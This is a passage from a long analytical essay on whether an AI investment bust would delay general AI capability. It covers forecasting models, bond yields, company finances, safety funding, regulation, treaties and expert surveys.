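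The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats this question in more detail. It distinguishes between writing code and "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. When the group assumed slower growth in compute and research staff, the model's date for a superhuman programmer moved back by about one year. The change in assumptions was modest, and the model doesn't include a bust.

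The group also asked what would happen after AI had automated all AI research, if neither compute nor coding ability improved any further. Better research taste would produce better AI, which would have even better taste, but good ideas would also become harder to find. In 38% of simulations the first effect is stronger, and each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research takes less time than the last. In the middle case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

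How much a bust would delay progress depends heavily on this difference. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, even an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 3.3 years, so in practice AI would improve until it hit some other limit, and a bust would cause little delay. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings would take 26 years, and AI Futures Project describes runs in which progress stalls until more compute arrives. A bust would then delay progress about as much as it does when people do the research.

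A bust would therefore do the most damage if it came shortly before AI could take over the research, because the laboratories would lose both the compute and the help they were about to get from AI. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has already doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This suggests that some of the help has arrived, but people at Anthropic still direct the work.

A three-year bust that began in 2027 and then ended completely would delay progress by roughly one to two years, if AI advanced during the bust at between 0.7 and a third of the pace it would otherwise have kept. One year fits best for programming and mathematics, where AI systems can already test many of their own ideas. Two years is the better guess for general cognitive capability, because AI has improved much more slowly at research judgement and learning on the job. The delay could exceed two years if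 spending fell far enough to push the pace below a third.

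## What a crash or bust would do to beliefs, to AI's builders and to safety work

A bust would delay AI by cutting off its money, and a crash could also change what people believe about AI. A participant in an October 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum distinguished finance as an input to AGI from finance as an indicator of it. (Effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on AI safety.) Money is an input because it buys chips and pays researchers. Share prices are an indicator because investors lose money when they misjudge AI companies, so a fall might mean they have noticed that progress is stalling.

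A cut in the resources for AI doesn't always coincide with evidence that its methods have stopped working. A ban on new data centres would limit computing power without providing any such evidence. A run of disappointing models would be evidence against the methods, even if companies kept spending.

### How far a crash should change anyone's mind

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress is stalling. She thinks a crash in the next year is 70% likely if it is, and 35% likely if it isn't, because AI shares also fall for other reasons. By Bayes' rule, after a crash she should put the chance of a stall at:

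(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.35) = 0.21 / 0.455 ≈ 46%

That is a substantial change, but she should still think it slightly more likely than not that progress is continuing. The 35% is her guess, though AI shares do fall a lot. Nvidia's lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022, and ChatGPT came out about six weeks after the second low. In his essay on a possible crash in AI shares, Benjamin Todd estimated from option prices that Nvidia's shares had about a 15% chance of halving in any one year.

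If she knows what caused the crash, she should ask how likely a crash with that cause was if progress was stalling, and how likely if it wasn't. Investors would sell because of higher interest rates or an election result about as readily in either case. If such a crash was 20% likely either way, her estimate of the chance of a stall stays at 30%. If a stall would make investors a little more nervous, so that the crash was 22% likely with a stall and 20% likely without one, her estimate rises only to 32%.

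The first falls after the November 2026 elections seem to have been of this kind. The next day, shares in the power company Vistra fell 14% and shares in Vertiv, which makes data centre equipment, fell 13%, while some of the biggest technology companies' shares rose (Gioino 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). Investors who had lost faith in AI itself would probably have sold the technology shares too. Those shares did fall a day later, so the cause of the wider crash is less clear.

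Anyone who revises their estimate of AI's prospects when AI shares fall must also revise it when they rise. With the same numbers, a year without a crash lowers the chance of a stall from 30% to 0.09 / 0.545, or about 17%. A sceptic who would treat a crash as proof should therefore have become less sceptical as AI shares soared over the previous decade, and enthusiasts who cited that rise as evidence should count the fall against their view.

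Tests of the models are better evidence of AI progress than share prices, which also depend on profits. A price war could ruin AI companies while their models kept improving. Another participant in the forum discussions had read many analysts' reports on AI companies and never seen AGI treated as a serious possibility. The analysts expected things like better spreadsheets and automated customer service. If investors never priced in AGI, a crash can't show that they have stopped expecting it.

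### Interest rates as evidence

Some economists think bonds are a better guide than shares. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider two extreme outcomes, AI that raises economic growth above 30% a year and AI that kills everyone. People who expected to be much richer soon would have less reason to save, and so would people who expected to be dead. Borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise in either case. In the standard model:

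i = ρ + δ + γg

Here i is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption. γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 0.5%, δ is zero and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 2.5%, and growth of 30% gives 30.5%.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth would raise both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount them. AI shares could therefore fall because investors had become more confident of rapid growth.

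In the forum post that led to the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% in March 2026 and said this was still far below what it would be if investors shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco. By mid-July it was 3.05%, the highest since the US government reintroduced 30-year inflation-linked bonds in 2010, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026).

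But even these rates are compatible with investors seeing a fair chance of transformative AI. Suppose a bond pays out once, in 30 years, and the payment will be worth almost nothing to its owner if transformative AI has arrived by then, because the owner will be either very rich or dead. If investors give this a probability p, the bond's price falls by a fraction p, and its yearly yield rises by about −ln(1 − p)/30. A 20% chance adds only 0.7 percentage points, a 50% chance adds 2.3 and a 90% chance adds 7.7. Today's rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of transformative AI, but they don't rule out investors giving it a one-in-five chance.

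General cognitive capability might also arrive without 30% growth, for instance if a shortage of robots or power plants held the economy back. Halperin says that even 5% growth, which he would find astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. By the standard model, investors responded to better AI by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. A 2025 post with the same title on the blog Marginal Revolution summed up an early version of the results as "No". Andrews and Farboodi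 conclude nearly the opposite, that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because otherwise model releases wouldn't move government bonds at all.

AI news doesn't explain why interest rates have risen since 2020 either. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) estimates that the natural rate, the real interest rate to expect once temporary shocks have passed, has risen by about one percentage point. Over the three-day periods around AI releases, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest is still unexplained. Some of the later increases had no obvious connection to AI. Yields jumped after the US tariffs of April 2025 and again after the start of the US-Iran war (Econbrowser, *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases*, 2026).

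Economists can also explain falling yields without assuming that investors are pessimistic about AI. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields rose after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so the overall effect of AI releases on yields may be smaller than it first appeared.

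The economist Caleb Maresca's models give opposite results for how AI could affect interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people who expect transformative AI could push rates up well before it arrives. In a later model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), rates fall to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. If economists can't agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates, we can't learn much from bond yields about when AGI will arrive.

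### Which companies could keep building

Most predictions about the AI industry after a bust are conjecture, but they can start from the companies' finances in late 2026.

| Group | Evidence in late 2026 | Conjecture about a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Large older businesses and mostly high credit ratings, but free cash flow mostly negative | They cut spending, survive and buy from those that don't |
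| Anthropic | Positive cash flow in the first half of the year and a record share listing | It survives but trains its models more cheaply |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion of annualised revenue, a missed sales target and a continuing need for investors | It shrinks or sells itself |
| Neoclouds | Heavy debts and a few large customers | Several fail and their creditors sell the chips |

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave would probably fail first. Investors feared a reckoning for smaller firms after the November elections, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). Gioino notes that a slowdown in building permits in Texas would hurt CoreWeave before it hurt its main customers, the hyperscalers.

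AI developers can adjust more easily than cloud companies. A reader of the LessWrong post *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* pointed out that developers can cut training and research at short notice, while cloud companies have already paid for data centres that need years of use to earn back their cost. A glut would make computing cheaper for developers, which might offset much of the money they lost from investors. The reader thought losing the technology giants' support would harm developers more.

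Another reader doubted that many developers would fail at once and expected larger companies to buy any that did, with OpenAI perhaps becoming part of Microsoft. The post's author replied that one big failure would spread, because the industry depends on investors believing the same story about future profits. The circular deals among chip makers, cloud companies and developers make the author's view more plausible, since one company's failure would directly reduce another's sales.

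Takeovers would preserve a lot of knowledge but leave fewer independent companies trying to build general cognitive capability. Part of Piper's case was that thousands of people are attempting it in many different ways. If three or four companies owned nearly all the large data centres, they might all neglect the same promising idea.

### What cheap chips would do

Second-hand chips would help smaller developers, but not enough for most to compete with the leaders. Renting an H100 cost about $2.74 an hour in October 2026, and running one costs its owner about $0.40. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. If a bust pushed the rent down to the running cost, the cost of that run would fall from about $190 million to $28 million. A government research programme or a medium-sized company could afford that, but few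 universities could. The run would also need about 32,000 linked chips for three months, so somebody would have to keep a large data centre intact instead of selling it in pieces.

Universities would gain more from being able to run many small experiments. A $100,000 grant would pay for about 250,000 chip-hours instead of 36,000. American universities similarly bought cheap fibre for their research networks after the telecoms bust.

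We can only guess what researchers would do with the chips. The post about a market crash raises the concern that researchers who no longer had to release products would follow their own curiosity and invent more efficient kinds of AI. It also quotes the investment firm Sequoia Capital, which argued that cheaper computing would help start-ups and that investors would bear most of the losses. If these arguments are right, a bust could speed up the search for a missing idea even as it slowed the growth of the largest models. AI's second winter offers weak support for this. Useful ideas did come from outside the mainstream, but they took decades to produce results.

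### Whether governments would step in

Americans were arguing about a rescue before the crash had gone far. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 1 November 2026) reported that President Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies. Kyrylenko, writing for a conservative magazine, objected that this would concentrate power in Washington. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also opposes a rescue. In the institute's report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse one.

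The US government rescued General Motors in 2009 and took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, but it let WorldCom and Global Crossing go bankrupt in 2002. Rivalry with China would be an argument for helping AI companies. But voters who had just backed limits on data centres might be angry to see their taxes pay for them, and the party that had benefited from anger about data centres would control Congress.

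A government could also let shareholders lose their money but keep the research going, for instance by buying a bankrupt company's data centres or paying for computing itself. This seems more likely than a full bailout, because it would be cheaper and easier to defend. A long bust would then harm progress less than if research depended on private money alone.

### Whether safety work would gain time

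A bust would give AI safety researchers longer to prepare. The LessWrong post *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* calls this the biggest positive of a bust. ("Alignment" means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) But extra time helps only if people use it, and a bust could slow safety work too.

Suppose general cognitive capability is N years away at the normal pace. A bust lasts D years, during which AI progress runs at the pace ratio r and safety work runs at a fraction s of its own normal pace. If both then recover, the amount of safety work done before the goal arrives, measured in years at the normal pace, is:

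sD + (N − rD) = N + (s − r)D

A bust therefore helps if safety work slows down less than AI progress does. In a three-year bust with AI progress at a third of its old pace, safety researchers would gain half a year of work if they kept going at half speed, but lose a quarter of a year if they fell to quarter speed. This calculation ignores the quality of the work. Some safety research requires studying the latest models, and some of the extra years might come before those models exist.

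According to Todd, s could be low because many people who fund AI safety work hold shares in AI companies. He believed that Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, still had investments in Meta, and other donors have stakes in Anthropic. An AI crash would probably coincide with falls in other shares and in cryptocurrencies, so donors' wealth might halve. He expected a noticeable squeeze on safety organisations, though a smaller one than in 2023, after the cryptocurrency crash. The size of the squeeze would depend on which companies fell. On 4 December 2026, for example, Anthropic's shares rose even as Nvidia's dropped.

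Some donors hold AI shares so that they will have more to give if AI advances quickly and the danger is more urgent. But they then have less to give in a bust, when extra time could make safety work unusually productive. One of Todd's readers suggested the opposite, buying investments that gain when AI shares fall. Another thought safety donors shouldn't own shares in AI companies, just as climate donors shouldn't own shares in oil companies, because they would be reluctant to support anything that hurt the companies' profits. Todd shared the worry about bias, but calculated that selling could mean giving up more than 90% of future returns if transformative AI arrived. Donors who sold some of their shares before a crash and kept the cash could at least keep paying researchers through it.

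### Credibility and regulation

People who warn about powerful AI could also be taken less seriously. The AI researcher Leo Gao expects that if a bubble bursts, people will go from calling AGI inevitable to calling it impossible, and he thinks many will go along with the change. He adds that forecasters who had predicted AGI soon would look worse if a bubble burst than if they had only been wrong about the date. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that the public will dismiss warnings about AGI as sales talk, that funders will leave and that talented young people will avoid the field.

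A swing that large would be irrational. In the Bayes example, a crash of unknown cause raised the chance of a stall from 30% to 46%, which is far from showing that AI can't reach general capability. But it has happened before. After the second AI winter, neural network researchers often avoided the term "AI". The swing might be milder now, because the forum posts predate Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which would still stand if share prices fell.

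One Effective Altruism Forum writer thinks the movement has accepted weak evidence that AGI is close, and hopes a burst bubble will make its members reconsider. A reader replied that even a 10% chance of AGI within the decade would justify safety work, so people who never claimed to be certain would have little to retract. This is a fair defence of the work, but it doesn't cover people who told the public that AGI was a couple of years away.

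*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that the same change of mood would create an opportunity for regulation, because executives short of money and attention would find it harder to resist restrictions, journalists would turn against the companies, and public anger would make new laws possible. It argues that acting then would be safer than acting after an AI disaster, when people may already have died and the systems may be much more capable. But campaigners would need allies well outside AI safety, such as artists, privacy groups and religious communities, and building those alliances takes years.

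Todd expects nearly the opposite, that new AI policy would be harder to pass for some years because the issue would seem less urgent. Both predictions could be right, but about different laws. After WorldCom's collapse in 2002, Congress passed strict new accounting rules but did little about the internet itself. An AI bust could similarly lead to rules about off-balance-sheet debt and circular deals, while interest in testing dangerous models fades.

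The 2026 elections also suggest that campaigners don't have to wait for companies to be weak. Gioino counts 41 ballot measures aimed at slowing data centre construction. Most of them passed, though AI shares had been at record highs a month before the elections. The measures limit construction but don't restrict what companies may train in the data centres. A crash could make stricter laws easier to pass, but a government that had just bought shares in AI companies would have a reason to protect those companies, unless it had made safety rules a condition of the money.

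Campaigners and researchers can prepare without knowing which prediction is right. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* recommends pointing to harm that AI already does, such as manipulating vulnerable users, because that evidence doesn't depend on a forecast. It also suggests working more closely with people who study AI's current ethical problems. Todd advises warning publicly that AI shares could crash. He estimated that a 50% fall might push back his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years but would hardly change how much he thought society should spend on safety.

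## What could keep AI from ever getting there

Anyone who says AI will eventually reach general cognitive capability assumes that researchers will have a real chance of success every year until they succeed. Even a small yearly chance makes success nearly certain over enough years, provided it doesn't shrink. If it dwindles, AI may never get there, even if no single event stops it.

To make this precise, let H be the hazard rate, the yearly chance of success, added up over all the years so far. The chance that AI has arrived by then is:

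P = 1 − e^(−H)

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same formula for the risk of an AI catastrophe. At a steady arrival rate of 3% a year, H reaches 1.5 after 50 years, so the chance of arrival by then is about 78%. The table compares this with three less favourable futures, with t in years from now.

| Yearly chance of success | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
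| Steady at 3% | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| 3%, but half that in a third of the years | 71% | 92% | 100% |
| 3% ÷ (1 + t/20) | 53% | 66% | 100% |
| 3% × e^(−t/20) | 42% | 45% | 45% |

The second row could describe a world with a three-year bust in every nine years, forever, which lowers the 50-year figure by only seven percentage points. In the last row, the yearly chance shrinks by about 5% a year (a time constant of 20 years). H therefore never exceeds 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, and the chance of arrival never exceeds about 45%. The third row starts with the same 5% decline, but the decline slows enough for H to grow without limit. AI would eventually arrive, with about a one-in-three chance of taking more than a century.

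Repeated busts therefore matter much less than a lasting decline. A single event could also end AI research for good. If each year brings a 0.5% chance of such an event and a 3% chance of success, success comes first with probability 3 / (3 + 0.5), or about 86%. Adding the busts from the second row lowers this to about 83%, because they delay success and leave more time for such an event to happen.

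### Harder ideas and fewer researchers

The best-documented reason to expect a decline is that new ideas get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, growth per researcher was falling by about 5% a year. Growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising.

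If the number of AI researchers stopped rising and the yearly chance of success was proportional to the flow of new ideas, that chance would at first fall by about 5% a year, as in the last row of the table. But new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. When discovery slows, difficulty rises more slowly too, and the decline looks more like the third row. Harder ideas alone would therefore mean a very long wait, but the chance of success would fade away altogether only if research effort also shrank.

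Research progress might stop if there were fewer people to do it. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s at a little over 10 billion. The economist Charles Jones showed in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) that if population then keeps falling, the stock of knowledge can level off for good. But only about one person in a thousand works as a researcher today, so countries could employ many more even with smaller populations. AI systems, which companies can copy, are also taking over part of the research.

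AI researchers don't think the number of researchers has been the main constraint on progress. Grace and colleagues asked them to imagine that the past decade had brought only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. These are opinions about a decade of rapid growth, so they are weak evidence about a century of decline.

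### Energy, chips and unprofitable work

Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that a shortage of data or energy could make progress slow or level off before 2030. Such a shortage would keep AI from ever reaching general capability only if it permanently left the world with less compute than that requires and better algorithms never made up the difference. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general capability is physically possible without enormous amounts of power.

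Computing also has a good deal of practical room to grow. One per cent of the world's electricity, about 35 gigawatts, could run 25 million H100 chips at 1,400 watts each, including cooling. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in a year, about 3,000 times as many as a training run of 10^26 operations. The chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so money would probably run short before electricity did.

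Chips could stop improving as transistors approach the size of a few atoms. If spending had also levelled off, the largest training runs would then stop growing. But researchers could keep experimenting, so this limit would keep AI from reaching general capability only if getting there required a much larger run.

Some mental work, possibly including thousands of specialised jobs, might also never repay the cost of automating it. For example, if teaching a machine a specialised kind of bookkeeping cost $50 million and saved $1 million a year, no company would pay for it now. If the cost were all computing and fell fourfold a year, it would drop below $1 million within three years, but if most of it went on experts' time, it might hardly fall at all.

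The cost of automating the last tasks is a serious obstacle if developers have to train AI separately for each kind of work. It mostly disappears if AI learns on the job as people do, because the same system could then learn many occupations. Whether the last tasks are worth automating therefore depends on whether researchers work out how AI can learn from experience, an ability that would be very valuable in the jobs that are profitable to automate.

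### Bans and agreed limits

Governments could stop AI more completely than investors could. But a ban would have to cover every country able to build large data centres, last indefinitely, and set its limit below general cognitive capability. None of the main proposals of 2026 clearly does all three.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

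Limits of this kind would mostly apply after AI had matched people. The first limit might apply sooner, because Altman and Brockman want it to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and people could lose that ability while AI still failed at some human work. Kaplan describes a version proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, in which each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. That would delay general capability, but prevent it only if companies never reached the milestone.

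Developers could also get around the proposed measure, which is how well a model predicts text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight models that predict text equally well and finds that their general capability still rose about 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models. If leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap would slow progress by about half at most.

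Four non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 November asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They argue that the companies violate California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the complaint lists developing AGI itself among the practices alleged to be unlawful. No court had ruled on the lawsuit by mid-November.

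An order like that would stop much of the world's most advanced AI work, at least during the appeals. But it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Congress could pass a law to override it. The United States would be unlikely to accept such an order for decades while China kept going, so a lasting ban probably requires a treaty.

Gan's model shows why a treaty could be hard to maintain. Two countries agree to pause, and each will comply only while it could respond in time if the other cheated. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheated would need less and less time to overtake the frozen technology. The lagging country would need 12 months to catch up at the start, but less than six after two years. In Gan's main example, both countries gain from the agreement for only about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it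 rules out an agreement from the beginning.

Gan chose these numbers for illustration, but they suggest that a lasting ban would have to restrict chips as well as research. A bust would help such a ban because compute would grow more slowly, violators would take longer to benefit from cheating, and companies would have less to lose from a treaty. This may be the most plausible way for a bust to contribute to a permanent stop, though nobody has much evidence on how likely it is.

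Even the more ambitious plans would pause AI development only temporarily. Gan describes one from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. AI would already have passed general cognitive capability before the pause, since that requires only competence.

Human cloning may be the best precedent for a ban that lasts. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly claimed to have done it since. But few people want a clone, and a country that bans cloning doesn't fall behind one that allows it. A machine that could do all mental work would be worth trillions of dollars and would offer a military advantage. The temptation to break a ban on building one would therefore be far stronger, and it would grow as chips got cheaper.

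### Catastrophes

A catastrophe would keep AI from ever arriving only if it killed nearly everyone or left the survivors permanently unable to rebuild an industrial economy. A war over Taiwan could destroy most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips, but companies could build new factories, so the effect would be more like that of a very bad investment bust. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, and the risk from AI at one in ten. That leaves roughly 7% for everything else, or about 0.07% a year. If AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, those other risks lower the chance that it ever arrives by only about two percentage points.

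AI might also cause the catastrophe itself, before it could do everything people do. Gan's baseline gives a 75% chance of disaster if nobody slows down during the 18 months AI takes to go from automating its own engineering to surpassing the top experts. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario and doesn't estimate it. About a quarter of the cumulative hazard falls in the first 15 months, which by the formula above means about a 29% chance of disaster in that period. For anyone who finds these numbers believable, this obstacle is much more serious than a bust.

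Some people try to settle the question by listing every obstacle and multiplying the chances of getting past each one. The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* does this for a much nearer date. In a discussion of the essay under the same title, a reader replied that many of the steps are correlated. For example, a world that builds far more chips and power plants will probably also have cheaper AI. Treating the steps as independent therefore makes success look less likely than it is. The same mistake is easy to make with lasting obstacles, since a world at peace with a growing economy would avoid several of them at once.

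### What experts expect

Surveys of experts have produced very different dates, partly because researchers keep asking about different things.

| Survey | What machines would have to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Over 90% of tasks, better than a typical paid worker | 2060 |
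| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

The first survey is from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the 2016 survey and explains that it deliberately set a higher standard. The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress*, and the two 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 researchers. The latest figure is from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*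 (2026) reports that, under the panel's definition, AGI could cost up to five times as much to run as a human worker.

Converted into hazard rates, these answers suggest that experts expect the yearly chance of success to stay fairly steady rather than vanish. Grace's respondents gave a 10% chance of machines mastering every task by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which implies a rate of about 3% a year in both periods. Their answers about occupations imply about 0.75% a year. The LEAP panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if they did, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying those by 80% gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, which imply a rate between about 1.7% and 2.7% a year until 2100, though combining medians like this is rough.

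Grace's survey can't show whether experts think AI might never arrive. Respondents to the question about tasks had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which excludes most catastrophes and arguably a ban. Grace and colleagues also fitted each person's answers to a gamma distribution, a curve that always climbs towards 100%, so every fitted forecast has AI arriving eventually.

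Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents for the years by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents could answer "never", but were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Only 4.1% ticked "never" for the 50% mark, and 16.5% did so for the 90% mark. Those who ticked "never" for 90% may still have expected AI to arrive, since their answer meant only that they would never be 90% sure of it. The answers were also somewhat careless. Asked which research approaches would help most, 17.8% of respondents chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet most of them must also have given dates.

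An older poll found far more doubt. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. The wording probably explains some of the difference from Müller and Bostrom's result, since a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of a mind. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked a different question, whether AI will ever have experiences of its own, and the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that it never will.

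### Why the wording moves the dates

Small changes to a question can move the answer by many years. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely success was by a given year, and asked the others by what year success would reach a given probability. The first group gave AI an even chance of mastering every task within 34 years, and the second group within 17. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate. The answers may differ because people have no settled forecast and take the numbers in the question as hints about what is reasonable.

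The format in which people give a probability can change their answers enormously when the event is hard to imagine. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered as a percentage. It was 750,000 times lower when they answered as odds of one in some number and were given examples such as being struck by lightning.

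The same critic found a subtler problem in an early LEAP question. The institute asked what share of panelists would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, then presented the answers as the chance of each description coming true. But a panelist could be certain progress will be moderate and still expect 28% of the panel to call it slow. The institute corrected its report, as readers acknowledge under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Answers to the 2026 question about AGI are real probabilities, though they still concern what panelists will say and not directly what machines can do.

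Experts' past forecasts give little reason to trust their exact dates. In 2023, Grace's respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) reports a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026. In the spring of that year, the median LEAP expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours by December, and METR announced one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

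Forecasters don't always err in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly about right. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice charity, concludes that every group of experts has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none is especially reliable. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about when AI will reach general cognitive capability. They are better evidence that most people who study AI expect it to, though the whole field could be wrong.

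### Where the critics think AI is going

Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton are among the best-known critics of language models, but they dispute how AI can reach general capability, not whether it can. Each has published a plan for reaching it. Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), subtitled "Four Steps Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence", proposes combining neural networks with explicit knowledge and reasoning. LeCun, who built the 1989 postcode reader, wrote *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He thinks a machine needs an internal model of how the world works, which it can't get from text alone, and he left Meta to start a company that builds such systems. His remark to *Time* that AI "almost always takes longer" than people predict, quoted in the newsletter *AGI Forecasting*, is about timing. He also objects to the term AGI, because he considers human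 intelligence specialised.

Sutton, who invented temporal-difference learning, objects that language models imitate what people say and don't learn from the results of their own actions. He is still more confident than many enthusiasts that AI will reach general capability. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said "the researchers will figure it out eventually", referring to how intelligence works, and he expects them to go on to superintelligence. But about a decade ago he gave a 10% chance that nobody would ever achieve human-level AI, and he may still think so.

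Other critics dispute that AI will ever reach general capability. Some hold that machines can't match human thought even in principle, or that no one could train them to. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while people move into new work, much of it directing and checking machines. If people's work keeps changing in response to AI, machines might master each old task and still never catch up. This is a good reason to expect people to stay employed for a long time, but a less convincing reason to expect a limit on AI's capability. A system that learned new work as quickly as people do would catch up, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't show that such a system is impossible.

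In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson says the myth is that the arrival of human-level AI is "inevitable, and only a matter of time", though he doesn't say it is impossible. People constantly guess at the best explanation for something surprising, as a doctor does with an odd set of symptoms, and Larson argues that nobody knows how to program this. He thinks that collecting more data wouldn't help, and that scientists can't schedule a discovery when they don't know what it is.

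AI's recent success at finding new proofs and software bugs counts against the first part of his argument, since both involve a lot of inspired guessing. The second part is stronger, because if an essential idea is missing, nobody knows the hazard rate, and it could be close to zero.

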